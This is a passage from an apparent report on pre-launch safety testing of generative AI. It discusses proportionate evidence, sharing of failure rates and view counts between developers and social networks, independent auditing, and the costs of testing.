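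Long studies can't be finished before every launch. Li and colleagues suggest matching the amount of evidence to the product, so that a persistent personal adviser gets more study than a tool for a single task. They also warn against using safety to justify unlimited monitoring. For example, counting repeated edits of one person doesn't require a psychological profile of the user who asked for them.

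### Missing data and who should run each step

Outsiders who can use a generator can test its failure rate, but they usually can't see how many harmful requests it receives or how many people view the results. Truong and colleagues had to simulate exposure because the EU's database has no view counts. They recommend that platforms also report when they detected each post, along with simple figures such as views, reshares and the account's follower count. This would let outsiders estimate how many people saw a post before the platform removed it, and whether any delay in removal came from detecting the post or from deciding what to do about it.

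| Task | Who should run it | Who should check it |
|---|---|---|
| Measure the failure rate | Developer | Independent evaluator with unpublished test requests |
| Count harmful requests and posts | Company that runs the generator | Auditor with a random sample of logs |
| Measure views and removal times | Social network | Regulator or approved researchers |
| Estimate harm from making and viewing | Social scientists, with people who have been targeted | Other research groups |
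| Set limits and decide when to stop | Senior managers of both companies | Regulator |

If different companies run the generator and the network, their contract should require them to share the generator's failure rate and the network's view counts. The developer needs the view counts to decide how low its failure rate has to be. The network needs the failure rate to decide how many reviewers to hire, and neither company needs users' names for these decisions.

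Independent checks matter because the company that runs the tests also profits from the launch. Kaur wants outside evaluators to judge both whether the model passed and whether the test was large and realistic enough to support the company's claim. A preliminary review of nine public safety documents from AI companies found only one result reported with the exact numbers of both harmful outputs and tests. An outsider needs both numbers to calculate even the basic 95% limit.

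Full testing can be expensive. According to Weidinger and colleagues, one run of HELM, a large set of language-model tests, on 30 models in 2022 cost $38,000 in access fees and took 20,000 hours on high-end graphics processors. A small network can save money by putting a low and a high value for each factor into the formula before paying for tests. If a private preview is the better choice at both ends of the range, the network can adopt it without running 60,000 tests to find the exact failure rate.
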